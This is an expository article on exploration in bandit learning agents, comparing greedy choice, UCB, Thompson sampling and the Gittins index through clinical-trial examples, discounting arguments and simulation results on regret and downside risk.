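# Optimism-driven exploration and limits on the losses of deployed learning agents

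## What does a learning agent risk when it tries something new?

A learning agent is a program that chooses among options, observes the results, and adjusts its later choices. It can find out how good an unfamiliar option is only by trying it, and the trial may go badly. Exploration means choosing an option for what it may reveal, even if another option is expected to turn out better now. Once the agent is in use, other people bear the losses, as when a reader gets a dull page or a patient gets the weaker drug. Researchers in statistics, economics and machine learning have asked how much exploration is worthwhile, why popular methods explore more than that, and what a designer can promise about the losses while the agent learns. A downside bound is such a promise, together with the assumptions it needs.

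The standard model is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the basic version. An agent faces K options, called arms, for T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a payoff drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent does not know the distributions, and it sees only the payoff of the arm it picked. For example, when a patient is given one of two drugs, the agent does not learn how the other would have worked.

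The bandit problem was originally applied to clinical trials. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) credits the Yale biostatistician Thompson with first stating it in 1933. Jacko also repeats the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Today the arms are more often advertisements, headlines or search results.

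### Beliefs and regret in a small example

Two treatments, A and B, each either cure a patient or do not, and their cure rates are unknown. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before seeing any data. Here a possible world is a pair of cure rates. A convenient prior for a cure rate is the Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After seeing some data, the agent holds a posterior, which is the prior revised by Bayes' rule. With Beta distributions, this revision only requires counting, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*. A cure adds 1 to the α of the treatment used, a failure adds 1 to its β, and the other treatment's numbers don't change.

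Suppose the first patient gets A and recovers. The posterior for A moves to Beta(2, 1), with mean 0.67. The second patient gets B and does not recover, so the posterior for B moves to Beta(1, 2), with mean 0.33. The next seven patients all get A, and five recover. The posterior for A is now Beta(7, 3), with mean 0.70, while B's is still Beta(1, 2). One failure is little evidence, so B's posterior still leaves a 9% chance that B cures more than 70% of patients.

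Regret measures what the agent loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If M is the mean payoff of the best arm and m(t) the mean payoff of the arm chosen in round t, then

R(T) = T × M − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(T)].

If A's true cure rate is 60% and B's is 80%, each patient given A adds 0.2 to regret, and a hundred such patients add 20 lost recoveries. The formula uses true means, so even a patient who recovers on A adds 0.2. Regret varies from run to run because the agent's choices depend on luck, and most theorems concern its expected value. Bayesian regret is the expected value when the average is also taken over the worlds in the prior.

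### Three rules for the tenth patient

Greedy choice takes the arm with the highest estimated payoff:

choose the arm k with the largest αₖ/(αₖ + βₖ).

The tenth patient gets A, at 0.70 against 0.33.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule takes the arm whose plausible best case is highest. It adds to each arm's average payoff a bonus that shrinks as data on that arm accumulate:

choose the arm k with the largest (average payoff of k) + c√(log t / Nₖ),

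where t is the round, Nₖ the number of times the agent has tried arm k, and c a constant that sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, A scores 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the tenth patient gets B. (Neither score is a possible cure rate. Only their order matters.) This is optimism in the technical sense: the rule ranks an arm by how good it might be. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, point out that the log t term keeps the rule from ruling out any arm permanently, since an early run of bad luck can always make a good arm look poor. The bonus has to depend on the evidence, though. Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 10*, of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a bonus of 5 for every arm. That is very optimistic, but it leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent can get stuck just as a greedy one can.

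Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, draws one possible world from the posterior and takes the arm that is best in it:

draw θₖ from Beta(αₖ, βₖ) for each arm, then choose the arm with the largest draw.

As a result, the agent picks each arm with exactly the probability it assigns to that arm being best. That probability is about 11% for B, so the tenth patient has about an eight in nine chance of getting A and otherwise gets B.

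### Why an agent has to explore at all

A greedy agent gives up no immediate reward to experiment, but it can settle permanently on a worse option. In the classic example, described in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025), the agent tries each arm once, and the best arm fails while another succeeds. The best arm's average is now zero and the other arm's average will always stay above zero, so the agent never returns to the best arm. Treatment B is in nearly the same position, because a greedy agent will return to it only if A's estimated cure rate drops below one in three. If B actually cures 90% of patients and A cures 70%, one unlucky patient leads to an expected loss of 0.2 recoveries for every later patient.

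A greedy agent can fail to explore even when its prior is correct. Slivkins states a theorem for an agent that chooses between two arms by their posterior means. The probability that it never tries the arm with the lower prior mean is at least the gap between the two prior means. If the prior means are 0.6 and 0.5, then in at least one run in ten the agent never tries the second arm, however good that arm is.

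Russo and colleagues simulated the failure with three arms that paid off 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, in ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each. If the 70% arm happens to succeed on its first two trials, its estimate rises to 0.75 while the untried arms stay at 0.5. Further trials pull the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so a greedy agent has no reason to try the other arms. Averaged over runs, the regret per round went to zero under Thompson sampling but not under greedy choice.

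Slivkins and colleagues show that greedy choice succeeds in the long run when every worse arm can be recognized as worse once its payoff is known. Otherwise, greedy choice has a positive chance of getting stuck, and its expected regret grows in proportion to time. They acknowledge that this chance may be very small.

*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) splits regret over a limited number of rounds into the loss from trying arms early on and the loss from settling on a worse one. The second loss is the number of rounds times the gap in payoff times the probability of getting stuck. Driving that probability to zero requires exploration that never stops, and over a fixed horizon the exploration may lose more than it saves by preventing that mistake. The paper's alternative is a greedy rule that starts each arm with enough imaginary trials and successes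 to make it look at least as good as the best arm really is. As the imaginary data increase, the probability of getting stuck falls exponentially, while the early loss rises. Tuned versions matched or beat Thompson sampling in the paper's experiments. The work shows that an agent can explore too much as well as too little, but it is hardly a case against exploration, since the imaginary successes are themselves a form of optimism that wears off as an arm collects real data.

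### When is exploration excessive?

Judging whether an agent explores too much requires a standard for the right amount. For a Bayesian agent, the standard is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward under the agent's prior, counting the value of information. In principle, the agent can find this policy by backward induction, starting with the last patient, for whom the best choice is the treatment with the higher posterior mean. For the patient before, the agent adds the expected value of the record it would have afterward to each treatment's immediate payoff, and so on back to the first patient. Strictly speaking, exploration is excessive when the agent explores more than this policy would with the same objective and prior.

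Giving the tenth patient B instead of A lowers the expected number of recoveries by 0.70 − 0.33 = 0.37. On the agent's current beliefs, knowing both cure rates exactly would add only about 0.015 expected recoveries per later patient, because B is probably worse and, where it is better, usually not by much. So if 25 or fewer patients remain, counting the tenth, even perfect knowledge could not make up for the loss from a single trial of B, and the Bayes-optimal choice is A. With ten thousand patients to come, perfect knowledge would add about 150 recoveries, and some trials of B are justified. Yet neither UCB nor Thompson sampling, in the forms above, takes the number of remaining patients as an input. Whether ten patients remain or ten thousand, UCB gives the tenth patient B, and Thompson sampling does so one time in nine.

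The optimal policy is hard to compute because the calculation has to cover so many possible records of successes and failures. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number on the order of h²ⁿ for n arms and h rounds. Two arms and a hundred rounds allow about 4.6 million records, which a computer can handle easily, but ten arms and a hundred rounds allow about 3 × 10²². Jacko argues that the difficulty is overstated for two arms, where exact solutions are feasible for much larger problems than most researchers believe. For most other versions of the problem, *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) is still right that solving it exactly with dynamic programming is usually intractable.

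A well-known exception arises when the arms are independent and each further step into the future multiplies the weight of reward by a constant below 1. The agent can then compute one number per arm, the Gittins index, and choose the arm with the highest. *The Gittins Index* (2025) surveys the cases in which this is optimal. According to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025), the resulting policy may try the best arm only finitely often and so never identify it. An agent that discounts the future has not necessarily explored too little when this happens, because the reward it would give up by searching further can exceed the discounted benefit.

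A separate objection to exploration is that the people who bear the losses may accept less risk than the agent's objective allows. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes a sum over all patients, so it will give the tenth patient a treatment that is probably worse whenever the expected gain to later patients is large enough. The tenth patient may reasonably refuse. Slivkins and colleagues describe exploration as wasteful and risky for the current user, and possibly unfair, since the benefits go mainly to future users. Even a perfectly Bayes-optimal agent can explore too much by the standard of the people exposed to the risk, so better computation will not meet this objection. Meeting it requires a different objective or a constraint on what the agent may do.

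Letting each affected person's preference settle the matter would be a mistake, though. Slivkins notes that individuals would rather benefit from exploration that others have done, so if everyone chooses for themselves, society may explore too little, and the best treatment may go untested because it looks poor on sparse evidence. A patient's refusal protects that patient but may harm later ones. How much risk to impose on one person for the sake of others is a question about consent and fairness that the mathematics of bandits doesn't answer.

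### Three meanings of downside

Anyone who wants to limit an agent's losses must say which kind of loss they mean. "Loss" can mean high regret in an unlucky run, worse performance than an existing policy, or damage that can't be repaired.

Unlucky runs matter because expected regret is an average over many runs, and a hospital usually gets only one. An expected regret of 10 lost recoveries could mean 10 in every run, or none in 99 of every 100 runs and 1,000 in the other. These two cases differ in their regret tail, the probability that regret in a single run is very large.

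A hospital that already has a standard treatment may care more about how the learner compares with a baseline policy, which is a trusted existing way of acting. Controlling the regret tail does not ensure that the learner does as well as the baseline. Suppose the standard treatment cures 80% of patients and the alternatives cure 50%. An agent that tests the alternatives on the first hundred patients and then returns permanently to the standard treatment has a regret of 30 in every run. That is excellent over 100,000 patients, and the tail is as thin as it could be. But the agent does far worse on the first hundred patients than the hospital would have done without it. A guarantee of matching the baseline does not limit regret either. If the standard treatment cures 50% and an untested one would cure 80%, an agent that always uses the standard treatment never falls below the baseline, but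 it loses 0.3 recoveries per patient indefinitely.

A catastrophe is a loss that later good performance cannot make up for. The basic bandit model cannot represent one, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 in any round, and the same arms are available in the next round whatever happened in the last. A regret bound proved in that model therefore assumes that catastrophes cannot happen. A baseline guarantee on total reward may not protect against them either, because it can let later gains offset an early disaster. An agent can also avoid catastrophe and still perform very poorly. For example, a medical agent that does nothing cures no one, though it may never cause an irreparable loss.

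Russo and Van Roy illustrate how much regret depends on which actions the agent is compared with. To explore "without risking terrible performance", they let the agent choose only among cautious actions, those whose worst plausible payoff is close to the best worst-case payoff available. They then measure regret against the best cautious action. The agent can therefore have low regret even when a much better action lies outside the permitted set, because the bound does not count the payoff lost by excluding that action. Whether the permitted actions are safe depends on what the agent considers plausible, and so on its prior.

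## How much exploration is worthwhile when the future is discounted?

An agent incurs the loss from a bad trial once, but it can keep using a good discovery for as long as it operates. How much it should risk therefore depends on how heavily it weights later rounds. An example with one unknown option is small enough to solve exactly.

A safe option pays s every round. An unknown option also pays a constant amount, but the agent does not know which: H, which is more than s, with probability p, or L, which is less than s, otherwise. One try reveals the answer. The agent has a discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future multiplies the weight of reward. A payoff of x in every round is then worth

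x + gx + g²x + … = x/(1 − g).

An agent that never tries the unknown option gets s/(1 − g). Suppose instead that it tries the option once and then keeps whichever is better. With probability p it finds H and gains (H − s)/(1 − g) over the safe option. With probability 1 − p it gets L for one round, goes back to the safe option, and ends up s − L worse off. So trying is optimal when

p(H − s)/(1 − g) ≥ (1 − p)(s − L).

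If the trial is worth making, the agent should make it at once, because each round of delay multiplies the net gain by g.

Suppose that a good discovery would add 1 per round (H − s = 1) and has a 10% chance (p = 0.1). The largest loss worth risking, s − L, is then 0.111/(1 − g), which is about 1.1 at g = 0.9, 11.1 at g = 0.99 and 111 at g = 0.999. It grows without limit as g approaches 1, so however large the possible loss, some discount factor below 1 makes the trial optimal.

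This depends on the agent being able to go back to the safe option. If a bad result were permanent, the agent would lose s − L in every later round too, and 1/(1 − g) would appear on both sides of the inequality and cancel. The largest acceptable loss per round would be 0.11 at any discount factor. Patience makes an optimal agent bold about losses that end, provided that it knows which losses those are. (It also has to have p right, since p is only the agent's own belief.)

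### Discounting and the length of a deployment

Now suppose that the agent doesn't discount, but knows that it will operate for exactly n rounds. A good discovery in the first round is worth n(H − s), so trying is optimal when

p × n × (H − s) ≥ (1 − p)(s − L).

This is the earlier condition with n in place of 1/(1 − g). So 1/(1 − g) serves as the agent's effective horizon, which is 10 rounds at g = 0.9 and 100 at g = 0.99. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, interpret 1 − g as the probability that the whole experiment ends at any given time. The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is then exactly 1/(1 − g). Under this interpretation, later patients are discounted because the experiment may end before they arrive, even if they matter as much as earlier ones.

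Suppose an agent with g = 0.99 runs for only ten rounds and the possible loss is 10. The agent calculates an expected gain of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it tries the unknown option. Over the ten rounds that actually occur, the expected gain is only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the trial loses 8 on average. The first ten rounds carry less than 10% of the total weight in the agent's objective, so it is mostly planning for rounds that will never take place. An agent with g = 0.9 would not have tried the option, because it would have calculated an expected gain of only 1.

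The mismatch can also make the agent explore too little. Over a thousand rounds, a loss of up to 111 is worth risking, but the agent with g = 0.9 will still risk no more than 1.1.

Even if the discounting agent's effective horizon matches the length of the deployment at the start, it will later exceed the number of rounds left. With one round left, the agent that counts rounds will risk a loss of only 0.11, the point at which the unknown option's average payoff equals s. The discounting agent's effective horizon stays the same, so it will risk as much on a new unknown option in the last round as it would have in the first.

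### The Gittins index

One try is not enough to learn the value of most options. A treatment that cures 60% of patients will produce a mix of successes and failures, and the agent has to decide after each result whether to continue. The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed with D. M. Jones in the 1970s, extends the calculation to such cases. It compares one arm with a safe option that gives a known reward λ each round. The arm's index is the λ at which the agent is indifferent between the two. The agent learns nothing from the safe option, so once it prefers that option, it has no reason to switch back.

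For the unknown option above, solving for the point of indifference gives

λ = [pH + (1 − p)(1 − g)L] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

This is an average of H and L in which the factor 1 − g shrinks the weight of the bad case. With H = 1, L = −5 and p = 0.1, the option's average payoff is −4.4. Its index is −1.8 at g = 0.9 and +0.5 at g = 0.99, and it approaches 1 as g approaches 1. Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, equivalently define the index as the highest discounted average reward that an agent can get from an arm by choosing when to stop playing it. The index is higher than the plain average because the agent can keep a good arm for a long time and drop a bad one early.

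An arm that pays 0 or 1, with a Beta(α, β) belief about its success rate, needs a numerical calculation. Let m = α/(α + β) be the posterior mean, and let V be the extra discounted reward from having the arm available beside the safe option. Then

V(α, β) = max{0, m − λ + g[m × V(α + 1, β) + (1 − m) × V(α, β + 1)]}.

The index is the smallest λ for which V is zero. In *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, Edwards (2019) guesses λ, computes V by working backwards from a distant stage, then raises the guess if V is positive and lowers it otherwise. Edwards's program computed 5,151 values in just over four minutes, despite the index's reputation for being hard to compute.

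Published tables give the Gittins index of an arm with a uniform prior, whose expected payoff is 0.5. The values for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.75 come from Katehakis and Derman. The value for 0.9 appears both there and in Weber's lecture slides, *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*. The value for 0.99 comes from *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015).

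| Discount factor | Effective horizon (rounds) | Index of an untested 0-or-1 arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.87 |

At g = 0.99, then, an agent should prefer a completely untested treatment to one that it knows cures 85% of patients.

The tables also give the optimal choice for the tenth patient, when treatment A had a Beta(7, 3) posterior and B a Beta(1, 2). At g = 0.9, the indices are 0.76 for A and 0.50 for B. At g = 0.99, B's index rises to 0.70, but A's is above 0.81. A is optimal at both values of g, whereas UCB chose B.

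### Why the highest index wins, and where it doesn't

When the arms are independent and the discount factor is constant, choosing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. This is surprising because the agent computes each arm's index without looking at the other arms, so ten arms need only ten separate calculations.

Weber presents a proof in which a gambler pays a casino a fee for every pull. An arm's index is the highest fee the gambler would accept to play that arm alone, if free to quit at any time. The casino starts each arm's fee at its index, then lowers the fee to match whenever bad results push the index below it, but leaves the fee unchanged when good results raise the index. Continuing to play is then never better than a fair bet, so the rewards from any policy are worth, on average, no more than the fees.

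The discounted total of those fees is largest when the gambler pays the highest ones first. Each arm's fee can only fall, and it changes only while the gambler is playing that arm, so always choosing the arm with the highest fee puts the fees in that order. A gambler who follows this rule never stops playing an arm while its index is above its fee, and so breaks even. The rewards therefore equal the largest possible total of fees, and no policy can do better.

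The argument fails if an arm changes while the agent is playing another one. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, give the example of a manager who tries out teams of job candidates. Two teams may share a member, and one candidate's performance may be informative about others with similar qualifications, so trying one team changes the value of the rest. A fixed horizon also causes trouble, because the time remaining runs down on every arm at once, whichever the agent plays. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, add that the theorem relies on decisions not being irrevocable. The agent can always return to an arm and find it unchanged, so the model excludes actions that destroy other options.

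*The Gittins Index* argues that comparing an uncertain option with a safe equivalent can still be a good way to design a rule where no optimality theorem holds. One such case is a fixed horizon, for which Villar and colleagues use a version of the index that counts only the rounds remaining. This version is not exactly optimal, but such rules typically come close. The index for the untested arm is 0.86 with 80 rounds left, 0.81 with 40, and 0.50 with one, when the agent has no later round in which to use what it learns.

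### Settling on a worse arm for good

An optimal agent that discounts the future may stop exploring before it has found the best arm. Suppose a hospital has a treatment it knows cures 75% of patients, and a new one whose cure rate has a uniform prior. At g = 0.9 the new treatment's index is 0.70, so the agent never tries it, although it has a 25% chance of being better. At g = 0.99 the index is 0.87, so the agent tries it. But if the first patient isn't cured, the index drops to 0.70 and the agent goes back to the old treatment permanently, because the new treatment's index changes only when the agent uses it.

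If the new treatment cures 90% of patients, the first patient will fail to recover in one run out of ten. In such a run, every later patient's chance of recovery is 0.15 lower than it would be with the new treatment. Averaged over runs, undiscounted regret therefore grows by at least 0.015 per patient and is infinite over an unlimited future.

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild considered a seller who does not know which of two prices will earn more. He proved that the seller's optimal policy eventually settles on one price with probability one, and that with positive probability this is the wrong price, an outcome called incomplete learning.

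The agent in the hospital has made no mistake by its own standards. It tried the new treatment, which a greedy agent would never have done. After one failure, it gives the new treatment only a 6% chance of beating the old one, and another trial would immediately lose 0.42 expected recoveries.

Whether incomplete learning is a fault depends on the measure. Francetich and Kreps point out that judging rules by undiscounted regret over an unlimited future favours those that are sure to find the truth and treats the losses along the way as secondary. By that measure, the optimal discounting policy has infinite regret. They also prove, for a model with finitely many hypotheses, that as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal policy's discounted average payoff approaches that of someone who knew the best option from the start. So for a very patient agent, the expected discounted loss from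 stopping exploration too soon is small, but it falls on whoever comes late. At g = 0.99, the 500th patient's recovery has less than 1% of the weight of the first patient's. That is reasonable if it reflects a real chance that the programme will have ended by then, but hard to justify to the 500th patient if the programme was always going to run for years.

### Where too much exploration comes from

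Discounting by itself restrains exploration. Chakravorty and Mahajan credit F. P. Kelly with the result that an arm's index never falls as the discount factor rises. An agent with a lower discount factor is therefore less willing to leave a known safe option. If an agent that follows the Gittins policy still explores too much for the people it serves, the most likely fault is in its objective, particularly a discount factor too close to 1.

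Villar and colleagues describe 0.99 as a widely used discount factor in the bandit literature, but it is a convention, not a value derived from how long a particular system would run. The choice matters because the optimal behaviour changes as the factor approaches 1. Kelly showed that, with 0-or-1 payoffs and uniform priors, it tends towards choosing the arm with the fewest failures and breaking ties by the most successes. If the factor is close enough to 1, the tenth patient therefore gets B, which has failed once, rather than A, which has failed twice but cured six.

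In *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, Russo (2019) found that when payoffs are normally distributed, an arm's Gittins index equals the g-quantile of the agent's posterior for the arm's mean payoff, where g is the discount factor, plus an error that vanishes as g approaches 1. At g = 0.999, the index is roughly the value that the agent thinks the mean has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding, which makes it a kind of upper confidence bound. Optimism can therefore be nearly optimal for an agent with a very long future, but the same degree of optimism is too much for an agent with a short one.

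Planning for a horizon that does not match the deployment can reverse individual decisions. Villar and colleagues compare a treatment with a Beta(6, 6) posterior (mean 0.5) and a less tested one with a Beta(2, 3) posterior (mean 0.4). At g = 0.99, the less tested treatment has the higher index, 0.673 against 0.650. With 40 patients left, the better-known treatment has the higher finite-horizon index, 0.608 against 0.607. An agent that still uses the index table for g = 0.99 near the end of a trial will give patients the treatment with the lower expected cure rate when too few patients remain to benefit from the result.

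An agent can also explore too much in the strict sense when its rule ignores the discount factor and the horizon, as standard UCB and Thompson sampling do. Villar and colleagues simulated 10,000 clinical trials of 148 patients each, with one treatment that cured 30% of patients and another that cured 50%.

| Rule | Patients given the better treatment | Average recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 50% | 59.2 |
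| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 |
| UCB | 72% | 66.0 |
| Greedy choice | 78% | 67.8 |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 |
| Finite-horizon index | 88% | 70.7 |
| Better treatment for everyone | 100% | 74.0 |

UCB and Thompson sampling did worse on average than greedy choice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Thompson sampling, because the trial used a modified version that spreads patients more evenly than the plain rule, especially at the start. Greedy choice also gave more variable results, with a standard deviation of 12.0 recoveries, against 7.1 for the Gittins index. Still, at least four more patients per trial recovered under both index rules than under UCB, because the index rules explored less. Francetich and Kreps likewise found in simulations that UCB and Thompson sampling can fall short of rules that account for the immediate loss from trying an option. Their problem is too complex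 to compute the optimal policy, so they could compare the rules only with each other.

The extra exploration in the 148-patient trial made the better treatment's advantage easier to detect. The trial detected it 81% of the time with equal randomization and 80% with UCB, but only 36% with the Gittins index, because so few patients received the worse treatment. If doctors will use the result to treat thousands of people afterwards, an objective that counts only the 148 trial patients omits most of the benefit.

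## Why do optimistic agents overlook how bad an option could be?

The Gittins index and UCB both score an uncertain option above its average payoff. The Gittins index weighs the expected loss from trying the option against the later gains, while UCB uses the top of a confidence interval as the score and ignores the size of the possible loss. This omission does limited damage when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, but when one option can do far more harm than another, it can lead an optimistic agent to start with an option that is terrible on average.

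### From a confidence interval to a choice

A confidence interval is a range around an arm's average payoff that very probably contains its true mean. Its width comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average of N payoffs exceeds the true mean by d or more with probability at most e^(−2Nd²), and the same limit applies to falling short by d. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, set this probability to 1/t⁴ in round t. Solving for d gives

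d = √(2 log t / N),

which is the bonus in their rule, UCB1. It is the UCB formula given earlier, with c = √2.

The error probability of 1/t⁴ is a compromise. If it is too large, the best arm's interval may fall below its true mean after some bad luck, and the agent may abandon that arm. If it is very small, the intervals are wide and the agent keeps returning to bad arms. UCB1's intervals are fairly wide. For the tenth patient, a treatment needs five trials before its bonus drops below 1. Until then, the top of its interval is above a 100% cure rate even if nobody has recovered.

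The agent chooses the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. Ranking arms by the middle of the interval would be greedy choice, and ranking them by the lower end would be pessimism, which steers the agent away from arms it knows little about. If every interval contains its arm's true mean, the chosen arm's upper end is at least as high as the best arm's upper end, which is at least as high as the best arm's true mean. The chosen arm can therefore be worse than the best one by no more than the width of its own interval. Either it is nearly as good as the best arm, or its interval is wide and trying the arm will narrow it.

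Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, explain that an optimistic agent either chooses a near-optimal action or learns from the experience that its estimate was too optimistic. Learning corrects the estimate, but the agent does not get back what it lost in the trial.

### Why regret grows slowly, and what the proof assumes

Auer and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on regret by counting mistakes. Suppose that arm i pays Δ less per round, on average, than the best arm. UCB1 tries every arm once, and after that it chooses arm i only if at least one of the following is true:

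- the best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus;
- arm i's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus;
- arm i's bonus is more than Δ/2.

Over n rounds, the last condition can't hold once the agent has tried arm i at least 8 log n/Δ² times, because its bonus is then too small. Any further trial requires bad luck in one of the averages. For given numbers of trials, each kind of bad luck has a probability of at most 1/t⁴. The numbers of trials vary from run to run, so the proof adds up the probabilities over all combinations, of which there are at most t². This gives at most 2/t² for round t, and the sum over all rounds is at most π²/3, or about 3.3. The expected number of trials of arm i is therefore at most

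8 log n/Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Each trial loses Δ on average, so the arm adds at most

8 log n/Δ + (1 + π²/3)Δ

to expected regret.

With cure rates of 80% and 60%, the bound is 369 lost recoveries over 10,000 patients and 553 over a million, so treating a hundred times as many patients raises it by only half. But over 1,000 patients the bound is 277, which is useless because giving everyone the worse treatment would lose only 200.

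The bound for UCB1 is also loose. Auer and colleagues cite a result by the statisticians Lai and Robbins on the fewest times, in the long run, that a rule can try a worse arm and still do well whatever the payoffs are. For these two treatments and 10,000 patients, the Lai and Robbins formula gives about 88 trials, while the UCB1 bound allows 1,846.

The size of the loss enters the proof only when the number of mistakes is multiplied by Δ. The theorem assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so Δ is at most 1 and a small number of mistakes means a small total loss. If payoffs instead range over an interval of width b, the bonus has to be b times as large, and the main term of the bound becomes 8b² log n/Δ. It still grows logarithmically, but if an arm can lose 1,000 in a single trial, the compulsory first trial alone may lose that much. If there is no limit on the loss, the theorem gives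 no bound at all. (Even with bounded payoffs, it limits only the average over runs, and a rare run can go much worse.)

### The possible loss drops out

The option with two possible payoffs shows what is missing. It pays H with probability p and L otherwise, while a safe option pays s. A Bayesian version of UCB sets a plausibility threshold ε, discards every hypothesis whose probability is ε or less, and chooses the option that is best under the most favourable hypothesis left. The agent therefore tries the unknown option when

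H > s and p > ε.

L does not appear in either condition. An optimal agent, in contrast, compares the expected gain, p(H − s)/(1 − g), with the expected loss, (1 − p)(s − L). Suppose H − s = 1, p = 0.1 and g = 0.99. The expected gain is then 10, so the largest loss worth risking is 11.1. With a threshold of 5%, the optimistic agent will try the option even if the possible loss is 1,000, which makes the expected loss 900.

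The same rule can also pass up an excellent bet. Suppose p is 4% and the possible loss is only 0.01. The expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is less than 0.01, but the agent never tries the option because H is below the threshold of plausibility. The distance between p and the threshold doesn't affect the decision, and neither does the discount factor. So changing the threshold won't fix the problem. A higher one prevents some reckless trials but also rules out more trials with small possible losses.

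UCB1 has no prior, so it can't dismiss an option in this way. It tries every arm once, however large the possible loss. L affects the arm's average, and so the agent's later choices, only after the agent has incurred the loss.

### A terrible first choice and its repair

Francetich and Kreps describe a case in which the Bayesian rule goes wrong at the first step. Two hypotheses each have probability one half, and each has its own best option. The best option under the first hypothesis yields slightly more than the best option under the second, but does terribly if the second hypothesis is true. The other option does reasonably well either way. The numbers in this table are invented to fit their description.

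| | Payoff if hypothesis 1 is true | Payoff if hypothesis 2 is true | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | −50 | −20 |
| Option B | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

The optimistic agent compares 10 with 9 and chooses A. It keeps choosing A until the probability of hypothesis 1 falls to the threshold, which may take a while if payoffs vary from round to round around these averages. Suppose hypothesis 2 is true, the threshold is 5%, and each result is twice as likely under hypothesis 2 as under hypothesis 1. The agent then needs five results to give up on A, and it loses an average of 59 each time compared with choosing B. Thompson sampling is only partly better, since it starts with A half the time. Francetich and Kreps suggest that an agent choosing at random in such a case should start with the safer option about 90% of the time.

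Changing the second step of the optimistic rule repairs it. The agent still discards implausible hypotheses and considers only options that are optimal under one of the remaining hypotheses. Among those options, it chooses the one with the highest expected payoff across all hypotheses. In the table, that is B, because A's possible loss lowers A's expected payoff.

However, the repaired rule can stop the agent from learning. In another of the paper's examples, one tool is always worth 10 and a second is worth either 12 or 1. Each costs 7 per round to use. The second tool is worth 12 90% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 10% of the time under hypothesis 2, and the hypotheses are equally likely. After costs, the first tool yields 3 per round, while the second yields an average of 3.9 under hypothesis 1 and −4.9 under hypothesis 2. The repaired rule selects the first tool, and the agent learns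 nothing about the second by using it, so it never switches. If hypothesis 1 is true, the agent earns an average of 0.9 less per round than it could, indefinitely.

The optimistic agent starts with the second tool instead. If hypothesis 2 is true, it loses 7.9 per round, but with a threshold of 5% it gives up after 2.5 rounds on average. Which rule is better depends on the discount factor g. At g = 0.9, the repaired rule's expected discounted total is about 4.5 higher, and at g = 0.99 the optimistic rule's is about 35 higher.

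### Right in the end, poor at the start

Francetich and Kreps also compared these rules with one that estimates the value of information directly. The knowledge gradient imagines that the agent will make one choice, see the result, and then have to settle on a single option permanently. It selects the option with the largest value of

(expected payoff now) + [g/(1 − g)] × (expected payoff per round of the option that will look best after the result).

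This gives the exact optimal condition for the option that pays H or L, because one trial reveals everything there is to learn. In other problems it is an approximation, because the agent could keep learning after the first result.

In the simulations, an agent had four tools and chose each day which ones to carry. A tool was worth about 15 on days when it was useful and about 1 otherwise. The payoff was the value of the best tool carried minus the cost of all the tools carried. The simulations used two models. In the first, exactly one tool was useful each day, so seeing how one tool did gave the agent information about the others. Two of the tools each had a 40% chance of being the useful one, and the other two each had a 10% chance. In the second, the tools were independent, and the agent could learn about a tool only by carrying it.

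Each tool cost 2 or 3, and the discount factor was 0.9, 0.96 or 0.99. With the two models, this made twelve settings, each run 10,000 times. Every run drew the true hypothesis from the agent's own prior. The runs lasted 64, 115 or 450 rounds, and the most patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, had the longest runs.

UCB and Thompson sampling usually found the best set of tools by the end of the longest runs, even in the independent model, where the greedy and repaired rules often did not. But their early payoffs were poor, and at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.96 their overall performance was mediocre or worse. The repaired rule earned more than Thompson sampling in all twelve settings and more than UCB in eleven. The exception was the independent model with expensive tools and the most patient agent, where thorough exploration should be worth most.

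The knowledge gradient ranked first or second among the feasible rules in every setting. It earned more because it avoided expensive searches for small improvements, not because it found an optimal set more often. In the independent model with cheaper tools, when three of the four tools were good, it finished the longest runs with an optimal set only 46% of the time.

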